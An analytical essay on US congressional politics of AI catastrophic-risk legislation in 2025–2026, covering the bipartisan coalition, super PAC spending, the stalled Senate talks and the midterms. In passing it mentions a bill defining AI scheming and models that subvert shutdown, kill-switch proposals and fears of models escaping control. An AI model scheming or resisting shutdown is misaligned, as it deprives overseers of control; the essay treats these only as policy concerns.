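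Members of the alliance had less in common on speech. Hawley complained that technology companies "decide who can speak and who not", a long-standing conservative grievance. Sanders worried more about AI companies reading everyone's messages. Many House Democrats also wanted rules against deepfakes and biased automated systems, and some conservatives would probably see those rules as censorship.

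The most serious split was over China. A treaty to pause AI would require the United States to negotiate with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from the technology entirely. The United States could in principle do both, as it did when it negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to technology. But a supporter of either policy could easily vote against a bill that included the other.

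### From a hotel in New Orleans to the Pro-Human AI Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, did much to bring these groups together. A meeting took place in New Orleans on January 26–28, 2026, according to the institute's *Keep The Future Human* page. About 90 people came, including progressive organizers, clergy, union representatives and supporters of President Trump. They did not know who else would be there until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming website that relied on *The Verge*.

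The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, including Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" humans in their jobs, relationships and decisions. It mentions national security and democratic government, but also childhood, family and faith. A signature is therefore better evidence of unease about AI than of fear of a catastrophe.

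The Future of Life Institute's earlier appeal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, was more specific. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Sanders went further and wanted a permanent ban.

On September 15, 2026, the institute held the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon followed him on stage and called on the government to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. The two men agreed about the "oligarchs", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, but speakers did not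 settle on which safeguards they wanted.

Trahan told the assembly that her bill should "just be the start". The announced speakers also included Blackburn, Casar, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Randi Weingarten, who leads a national teachers' union. Weingarten cited an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data as an example of the solutions she had in mind. Protecting that data is worthwhile, but it would not help prevent a model from escaping.

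Another speaker, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Her support could help a bill on catastrophic risk, but it would depend on the bill's other provisions.

The 2025 letter supporting Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill shows how such a broad coalition can agree on specific legislation. Its 22 signers ranged from the progressive group Demand Progress to the socially conservative National Decency Coalition. Only a few, such as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, worked mainly on AI. The others included labor, consumer, youth and anti-fraud groups. In the letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, they argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". They could all support the bill because it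 didn't make them choose between their concerns. A youth group could apply the argument to chatbots, and a safety group could apply it to a model that deceives its operators.

Advocates also courted members individually. The Federation of American Scientists listed Foster, Elissa Slotkin and Nebraska Republican Don Bacon among the expected guests at a gala it held with the Future of Life Institute in May 2026. Attending a gala suggests a willingness to be seen with people who work on catastrophic risk, though it commits a member to very little.

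### The campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The larger, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wanted light regulation and one national standard. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million together. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the group's mission of opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead.

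Former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action in response. According to *Public First Action*, a copy of its Wikipedia article, the group favors transparency, safeguards and export controls on chips. Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that Anthropic had given the group $20 million. Much of the alliance's campaign money therefore came from an AI company, even though distrust of AI companies is largely what holds the alliance together.

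Public First appealed to each part of the alliance separately. Its first advertisement promoted Blackburn's bills on children's safety and AI, while its Republican arm praised Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts for trying to keep chips from adversaries (Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). Voters could agree with either message without thinking about AI escaping human control.

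The safety side seems to have spent more, despite the industry's head start. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Two weeks later, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put pro-AI spending at just over $29 million. These figures come from different counts, but their total of about $77 million is close to the $79 million that the writer Molly White's tracker recorded for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

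Some safety donors were reacting more to Leading the Future's wealth than to its actions. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he gave because he feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if a "ruthless" group might target them. If he was right, the industry's money could keep politicians quiet even when it wasn't spent. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. Brockman had dropped plans to give it another $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

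| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), some of it from a pro-data-center group | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
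| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier models, and Public First spent nearly a third of the safety side's money on him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result therefore helped the industry network, Leading the Future, mostly by punishing one critic.

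In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". The nickname was about electricity and land, not loss of control of AI. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, probably more because it was a bad year for Republicans than because of AI.

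Win rates are not much help either, because a group can achieve a high one by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In the summer, CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the Bores race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

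Voters showed members of Congress that a candidate could oppose the AI industry and survive politically, but gave them much less guidance on what a law about catastrophic risk should contain.

### Was it only hostility to technology companies?

A skeptic could argue that members such as Hawley already disliked large technology companies and simply added catastrophe to their complaints, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), technology debates at earlier National Conservatism conferences were about censorship, economic concentration and culture. In his 2025 speech, Hawley gave one sentence to government inspection of frontier models and called protecting children "our lodestar". The excerpts his office published four days later, in *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at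 NatCon5* (2025), included jobs and children but left out inspection. In 2026 he warned that AI would gather power "into the fewest hands the world has ever seen", which expresses fear of the people who own AI rather than of AI acting on its own.

This explanation does not fit the text of S. 2938 well. Hawley already had other proposals that would hurt technology companies more than a testing program that fines them only for failing to cooperate, including repealing Section 230 and allowing lawsuits over training data. The bill also defines scheming and covers models that subvert a shutdown, neither of which would help a senator concerned only with jobs and market power. Staff or outside advocates may have supplied those definitions, so they don't prove what Hawley believed in 2025. But by September 2026 he was investigating existential risk under his own name. He also described his aims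 for testing in mild terms, telling Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

Some critics of the AI industry dismiss talk of catastrophe as advertising, because it makes the products sound powerful. Axios mentioned this argument when Sanders announced his ban. He could easily have adopted it, since he already had jobs, data centers and billionaires to campaign on, but he proposed banning superintelligence, no matter who builds it.

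The skeptic's explanation is weakest for Rounds and Nathaniel Moran, who wanted American AI to advance. It fits Blackburn best, because she had defended state AI laws for other reasons and was slow to join the testing bill. But she put a similar program in her own draft bill, which she did not need to do to protect children's safety or artists' rights.

For many members the two motives probably reinforced each other. Someone who believes that companies hid what they knew about harm to children has good reason to doubt their promises that a new model is safe. The motives would conflict if a bill strongly protected children and workers but provided only for voluntary testing of frontier models. Hawley would have several reasons from his 2025 speech to vote for that bill, but the text of S. 2938 would give him a reason to hold out for more than voluntary testing.

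## Why the bills did not pass

Almost no bills become law, whatever their subject. In the first fourteen and a half months of the 119th Congress, members introduced 14,273 bills and resolutions and enacted 79 of them, about 0.6 percent, according to GovTrack data used by TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site.

The share should rise, because Congress usually enacts about two thirds of its laws in its second year. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws from the first session. If those are a third of the eventual total, this Congress will finish with 216. The previous Congress enacted 274, the lowest total in GovTrack's records, which begin in 1973. The final total may be even lower than 216, since the legislative data site Legis1 had counted only 101 laws as of June 2026.

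AI bills have done about as badly as the rest. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI-related bills introduced and one passed. At the overall rate in TribLive's figures, the expected number is:

145 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.8 laws

One law is therefore about what Congress would have passed if it had treated AI like any other subject. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different dates and many successful bills only name a post office. It also omits provisions that members add to larger bills, such as the AI sections of the defense law.

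State legislatures have passed many more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, more than any other G20 country passed, and 150 state AI laws in 2025 alone.

The low base rate is enough to explain why a bill like S. 1792, the whistleblower bill, did not pass. It had little visible opposition but never got a markup. The base rate is less useful for explaining what happened to the bill that the Senate majority leader and the chair of the responsible committee were writing in September 2026, because their bill had a much better chance of passing than most of the other 14,000.

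### The AI bill that became law

In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed only one enacted AI bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report.

The act's lead Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated with each other over catastrophic risk. Cruz chaired the committee responsible for the bill, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. The same senators, committee and president could therefore produce an AI law when they agreed on both the harm and the remedy.

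Agreement on the act was easier because the victims were identifiable, an existing agency could enforce the rules on platforms, and nobody could plausibly argue that the act would help China. Legis1 says that narrow AI bills attract support from both parties because they avoid harder questions, such as who is liable for what an AI system does.

A narrow scope is not enough to get a bill passed. The whistleblower bill was also narrow, but its sponsors did not control the relevant committee, and the White House did not campaign for it.

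### Seven explanations and what they predict

The explanations below can all be partly true. September 2026 helps test them because public attention rose sharply that month while the committee chairs, the president and the Senate's rules stayed the same.

| Main obstacle | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low public attention | A surge in attention leads to votes | Attention surges and no vote follows |
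| Committee chairs and leaders | Bills with sponsors in both parties wait without a markup or floor vote | Leaders schedule votes and the bills lose |
| Presidential opposition | Republican leaders avoid bills that Trump dislikes | Republican leaders push such a bill anyway |
| The demand for preemption | Bills that override state laws lose Democrats, and bills that don't lose Republicans | The parties settle the matter of state laws and still fail |
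| Disagreement over agency and powers | Members agree that AI is dangerous but back different bills | Members unite behind one bill and it still fails |
| Industry spending | Bills fail when companies oppose them and move when companies want them | Companies ask for a law and don't get one |
| The calendar | Bills advance steadily until time runs out | Leaders have time and use it for something else |

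### What happened when attention surged

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly expressed fears about their companies' products. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two months earlier.

Members responded quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections.

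By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, S. 2938, writing that Congress "cannot delay legislating" on frontier AI much longer. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

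None of this led to a vote on a safety bill. Solender reported that Johnson had signaled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after Election Day. By September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Attention alone therefore cannot explain the failure. It started the Senate talks, and three weeks was arguably too short for it to do more, but Congress can move fast in a crisis. Solender's examples of bipartisan laws that followed crises include the 2022 gun safety law, which Congress passed a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The president at that time wanted a law, unlike the president in 2026.

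The surge may also have reached Republican senators less than it reached the press. Several of them told Roll Call that the group did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on September 15, the day Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote became public.

### How the Senate talks stalled

The negotiators never published their draft, so what is known of it comes from Senate aides, a lobbyist and others who spoke to Reuters. The bill would have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers had taken those steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*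 (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

The draft would also have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws.

This was a strong proposal for Cruz to consider, who had led the Senate campaign to block state AI laws and promoted waivers from federal rules. But he described its purpose more narrowly. On X, he wrote of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, while Coxon's recent warning and the Hugging Face incident were about loss of control.

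The talks were in trouble almost as soon as they became public. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that senators disagreed over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns on X two days earlier. Roll Call reported that she was not part of the negotiations, although she had previously given feedback. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

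Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to Stan, the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

On September 14, Gold and Wu still thought the talks could advance that week (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). A day later, Thune called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure it would get any traction. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup, but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?"

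On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Leaving Cantwell out was probably a mistake. A bill needed support from more Democrats than Klobuchar, both in committee, where Cantwell led the Democrats, and on the floor, where it needed 60 votes. Cantwell's public objections also make it hard to blame the stall only on President Trump, who dismissed AI risk as a hoax five days after she posted them.

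### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day the stall became public, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

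Warner said that the request was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who didn't think Congress needed to act. But his bill did not have a number yet. He is unlikely to have expected Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, to let it through, though the request did make Cruz explain his position in public.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to address the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

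Cruz was poorly placed to make that last complaint, because nobody outside the talks could read his own bill. His complaint about power was stronger, because Warner was proposing to put the new board in the Commerce Department, which he had criticized in August for its opaque action against Anthropic's models. Warner could reply that written standards would restrain officials more than improvised export controls had. A right of appeal to a court, like the one in Cruz's draft, might have resolved much of the objection.

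Two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, spoke for the bill. As with any blocked request, the remaining senators' views were not recorded.

Two weeks earlier, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had planned his own request for unanimous consent, for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought a broader AI bill certainly could not pass before the midterms and probably could not pass in the lame-duck session either.

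Kennedy, Warner, Cruz and Hawley all wanted safety legislation, but they disagreed about who should have the power to test or stop a model. Kennedy would have left that power with the companies, Warner would have created a board, and Cruz wanted judges involved. Hawley's bill would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory testing before release, which he called for again in a *Washington Post* op-ed on the day of Warner's request.

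### The Speaker, the president and the White House's alternatives

In the House, Johnson was a more direct obstacle. On September 13 he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Two days later he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and that AI companies "can self-police" and "can self-regulate". His opposition could keep the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act off the House floor even though both had Republican sponsors.

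In a social media post on September 14, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Few Republicans repeated this in public. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", but he was retiring and had little to fear from Trump. Hawley, who was not retiring, kept asking for a vote, and Brett Guthrie, a House committee chair, still backed a kill switch in October. So Trump's opposition did not silence his party, but it probably mattered more to leaders, who had little reason to spend scarce floor time on a bill he might veto.

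The White House also gave Republicans something to support in place of a law. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up the voluntary review of frontier models before release. Officials shared an outline of the process with a few companies in August but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them, LaCasse reported.

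The review was not always voluntary in practice. Warner and four other senators wrote in their letter that OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for the legal basis of that action, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models, without any law, process or oversight.

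On September 29, while Warner's bill was failing in the Senate, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The lunch led to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed some steps that it might "over time" make sense to put into law.

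Johnson praised the industry's promise of internal controls and layers of internal and external review, and did not commit to any legislation. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." Schatz had asked on the Senate floor that day whether companies heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves or maximize their value.

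By December the administration had become more demanding, and its Super Intelligence Force, or "SI Force", was making frontier developers hire outside auditors. This undercuts the argument that AI needs no guardrails, but it may also have made a law seem less necessary. Republicans could now say that the president was already dealing with the problem, without having to vote for a new regulator.

### The best arguments against passing a bill

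Johnson's main argument was that America would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on developing AI. This objection applies mainly to the pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed, since most of the other bills would let companies keep developing AI.

Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June partly supports his claim. But the action cut off American users as well as foreign ones, and Warner and his colleagues pointed out that the stock price of a Chinese AI company roughly doubled afterward. A law written for the purpose could be less disruptive.

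Cruz's warning about haste may be the strongest of these arguments. Even S. 2938, whose sponsors worked without the pressure of September, contained carelessly drafted timing provisions. Correcting a bad law would normally take another 60 votes in the Senate. But a markup is the usual protection against careless drafting, and scheduling one was up to Cruz.

Tillis offered a more patient version, in which the industry would start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how it should regulate itself, with consequences for companies that broke the rules. Congress could then put some of those rules into law. He compared the result to international standards for quality management. Companies know the most about their models, and standards they had already tried would be easier to enforce. But Tillis set no deadline, so a company that disliked a proposed standard would benefit from delay.

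### How well the explanations hold up

Preemption and the dispute over powers best explain the stall in the Senate. Warner's bill apparently left state laws alone, and Cruz gave that as one of his objections. The draft from Cruz's talks would have overridden those laws, which Cantwell was wary of doing. In the House, some safety advocates and Democrats disliked Obernolte and Trahan's proposal because of preemption. An advocacy group also told Roll Call in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

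States kept passing laws, which made a bargain harder to reach. California's governor signed two more bills shortly before the September talks became public. One will have the state designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors. As states add rules, companies would gain more from a federal law that overrides them, and Democrats would give up more by agreeing to one.

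Preemption does not explain every bill's failure. Neither S. 2938 nor the whistleblower bill would have overridden state AI safety laws, yet neither reached markup. There is no direct evidence that Cruz was holding S. 2938 back to trade for preemption, though he might have been. The ordinary difficulty of getting a committee chair's attention is enough to explain why these two bills stalled.

The chairs also had other priorities. Cruz canceled an AI markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. A House subcommittee had already advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children in December 2025, some of them about chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

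Leaders and the president are the best explanation for why the bills did not pass the House. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each had sponsors in both parties, and members of both parties were publicly asking for action. Johnson did not allow a vote on either bill, so whether either would have passed cannot be known. The claim that leaders simply blocked action is much less convincing in the Senate, where the Republican leader was himself helping to write a bill.

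The evidence that industry opposition blocked the bills is mixed. In September, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection", and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to act. Gold and Wu described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks, but the talks stalled. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". If company opposition had been the main obstacle, OpenAI's support should have helped more.

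But OpenAI was only one company, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing any rule that would cost it much. The executives who signed the September accord gave Johnson his best reason not to legislate. Companies also have influence beyond campaign money. Stanford HAI found that they supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at AI hearings in the 119th Congress, up from 13 percent in the 115th. Long before September, industry spending may have shaped what leaders were willing to consider, and evidence from a single month cannot show whether it did.

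Lack of time explains less than members suggested. It explains why Congress did not finish a bill in September, but not why it had so little legislation ready. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution getting a vote in the time available, and he mentioned other priorities. Broad bills do take longer. The AI bill Ted Lieu introduced in May with Obernolte's backing fell under several House committees, each of which would have to approve its part (PYMNTS, 2026). But leaders set the schedule, and the House under Johnson left for six weeks with safety bills pending. S. 2938 had been waiting for almost a year.

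### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so from January 2027 they would choose the committee chairs and decide what reached the floor. A Democrat who might have accepted preemption of state laws in September in exchange for a federal safety rule now had good reason to wait for a better offer. Republicans who wanted preemption, however, had an incentive to settle while they still held the majority.

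The three main bills from early December fit this account, because none would override stronger state laws. But they came so late that, like the Romney group's bill of December 2024, they are best read as drafts for the next Congress.

In September, Schatz had wanted Congress to focus on AI in the lame-duck session, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. By early December, Congress had not passed an AI safety bill, though it still had a little time. Two weeks before the previous Congress ended, Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted only 137 laws from nearly 19,000 bills. The final total was 274, so half of that Congress's laws came at the very end. Most of them had presumably already been through a committee or a chamber, and the main AI safety bills had not.

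The new House Democratic majority was preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power for 2027, and its leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea. Bill Foster, one of those pushing for the committee, said AI was consistently among the top issues that voters raised with him. Democrats on committees that already oversaw AI were likely to resist because they did not want to share jurisdiction. In the Senate, Cantwell was next in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee.

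The election removed Johnson and Cruz as gatekeepers, but a safety bill will still need Trump's signature until January 2029 unless two thirds of both chambers support it. The most encouraging sign for supporters was probably a sentence in the September accord, which Trump signed, about one day putting the companies' promises into law.
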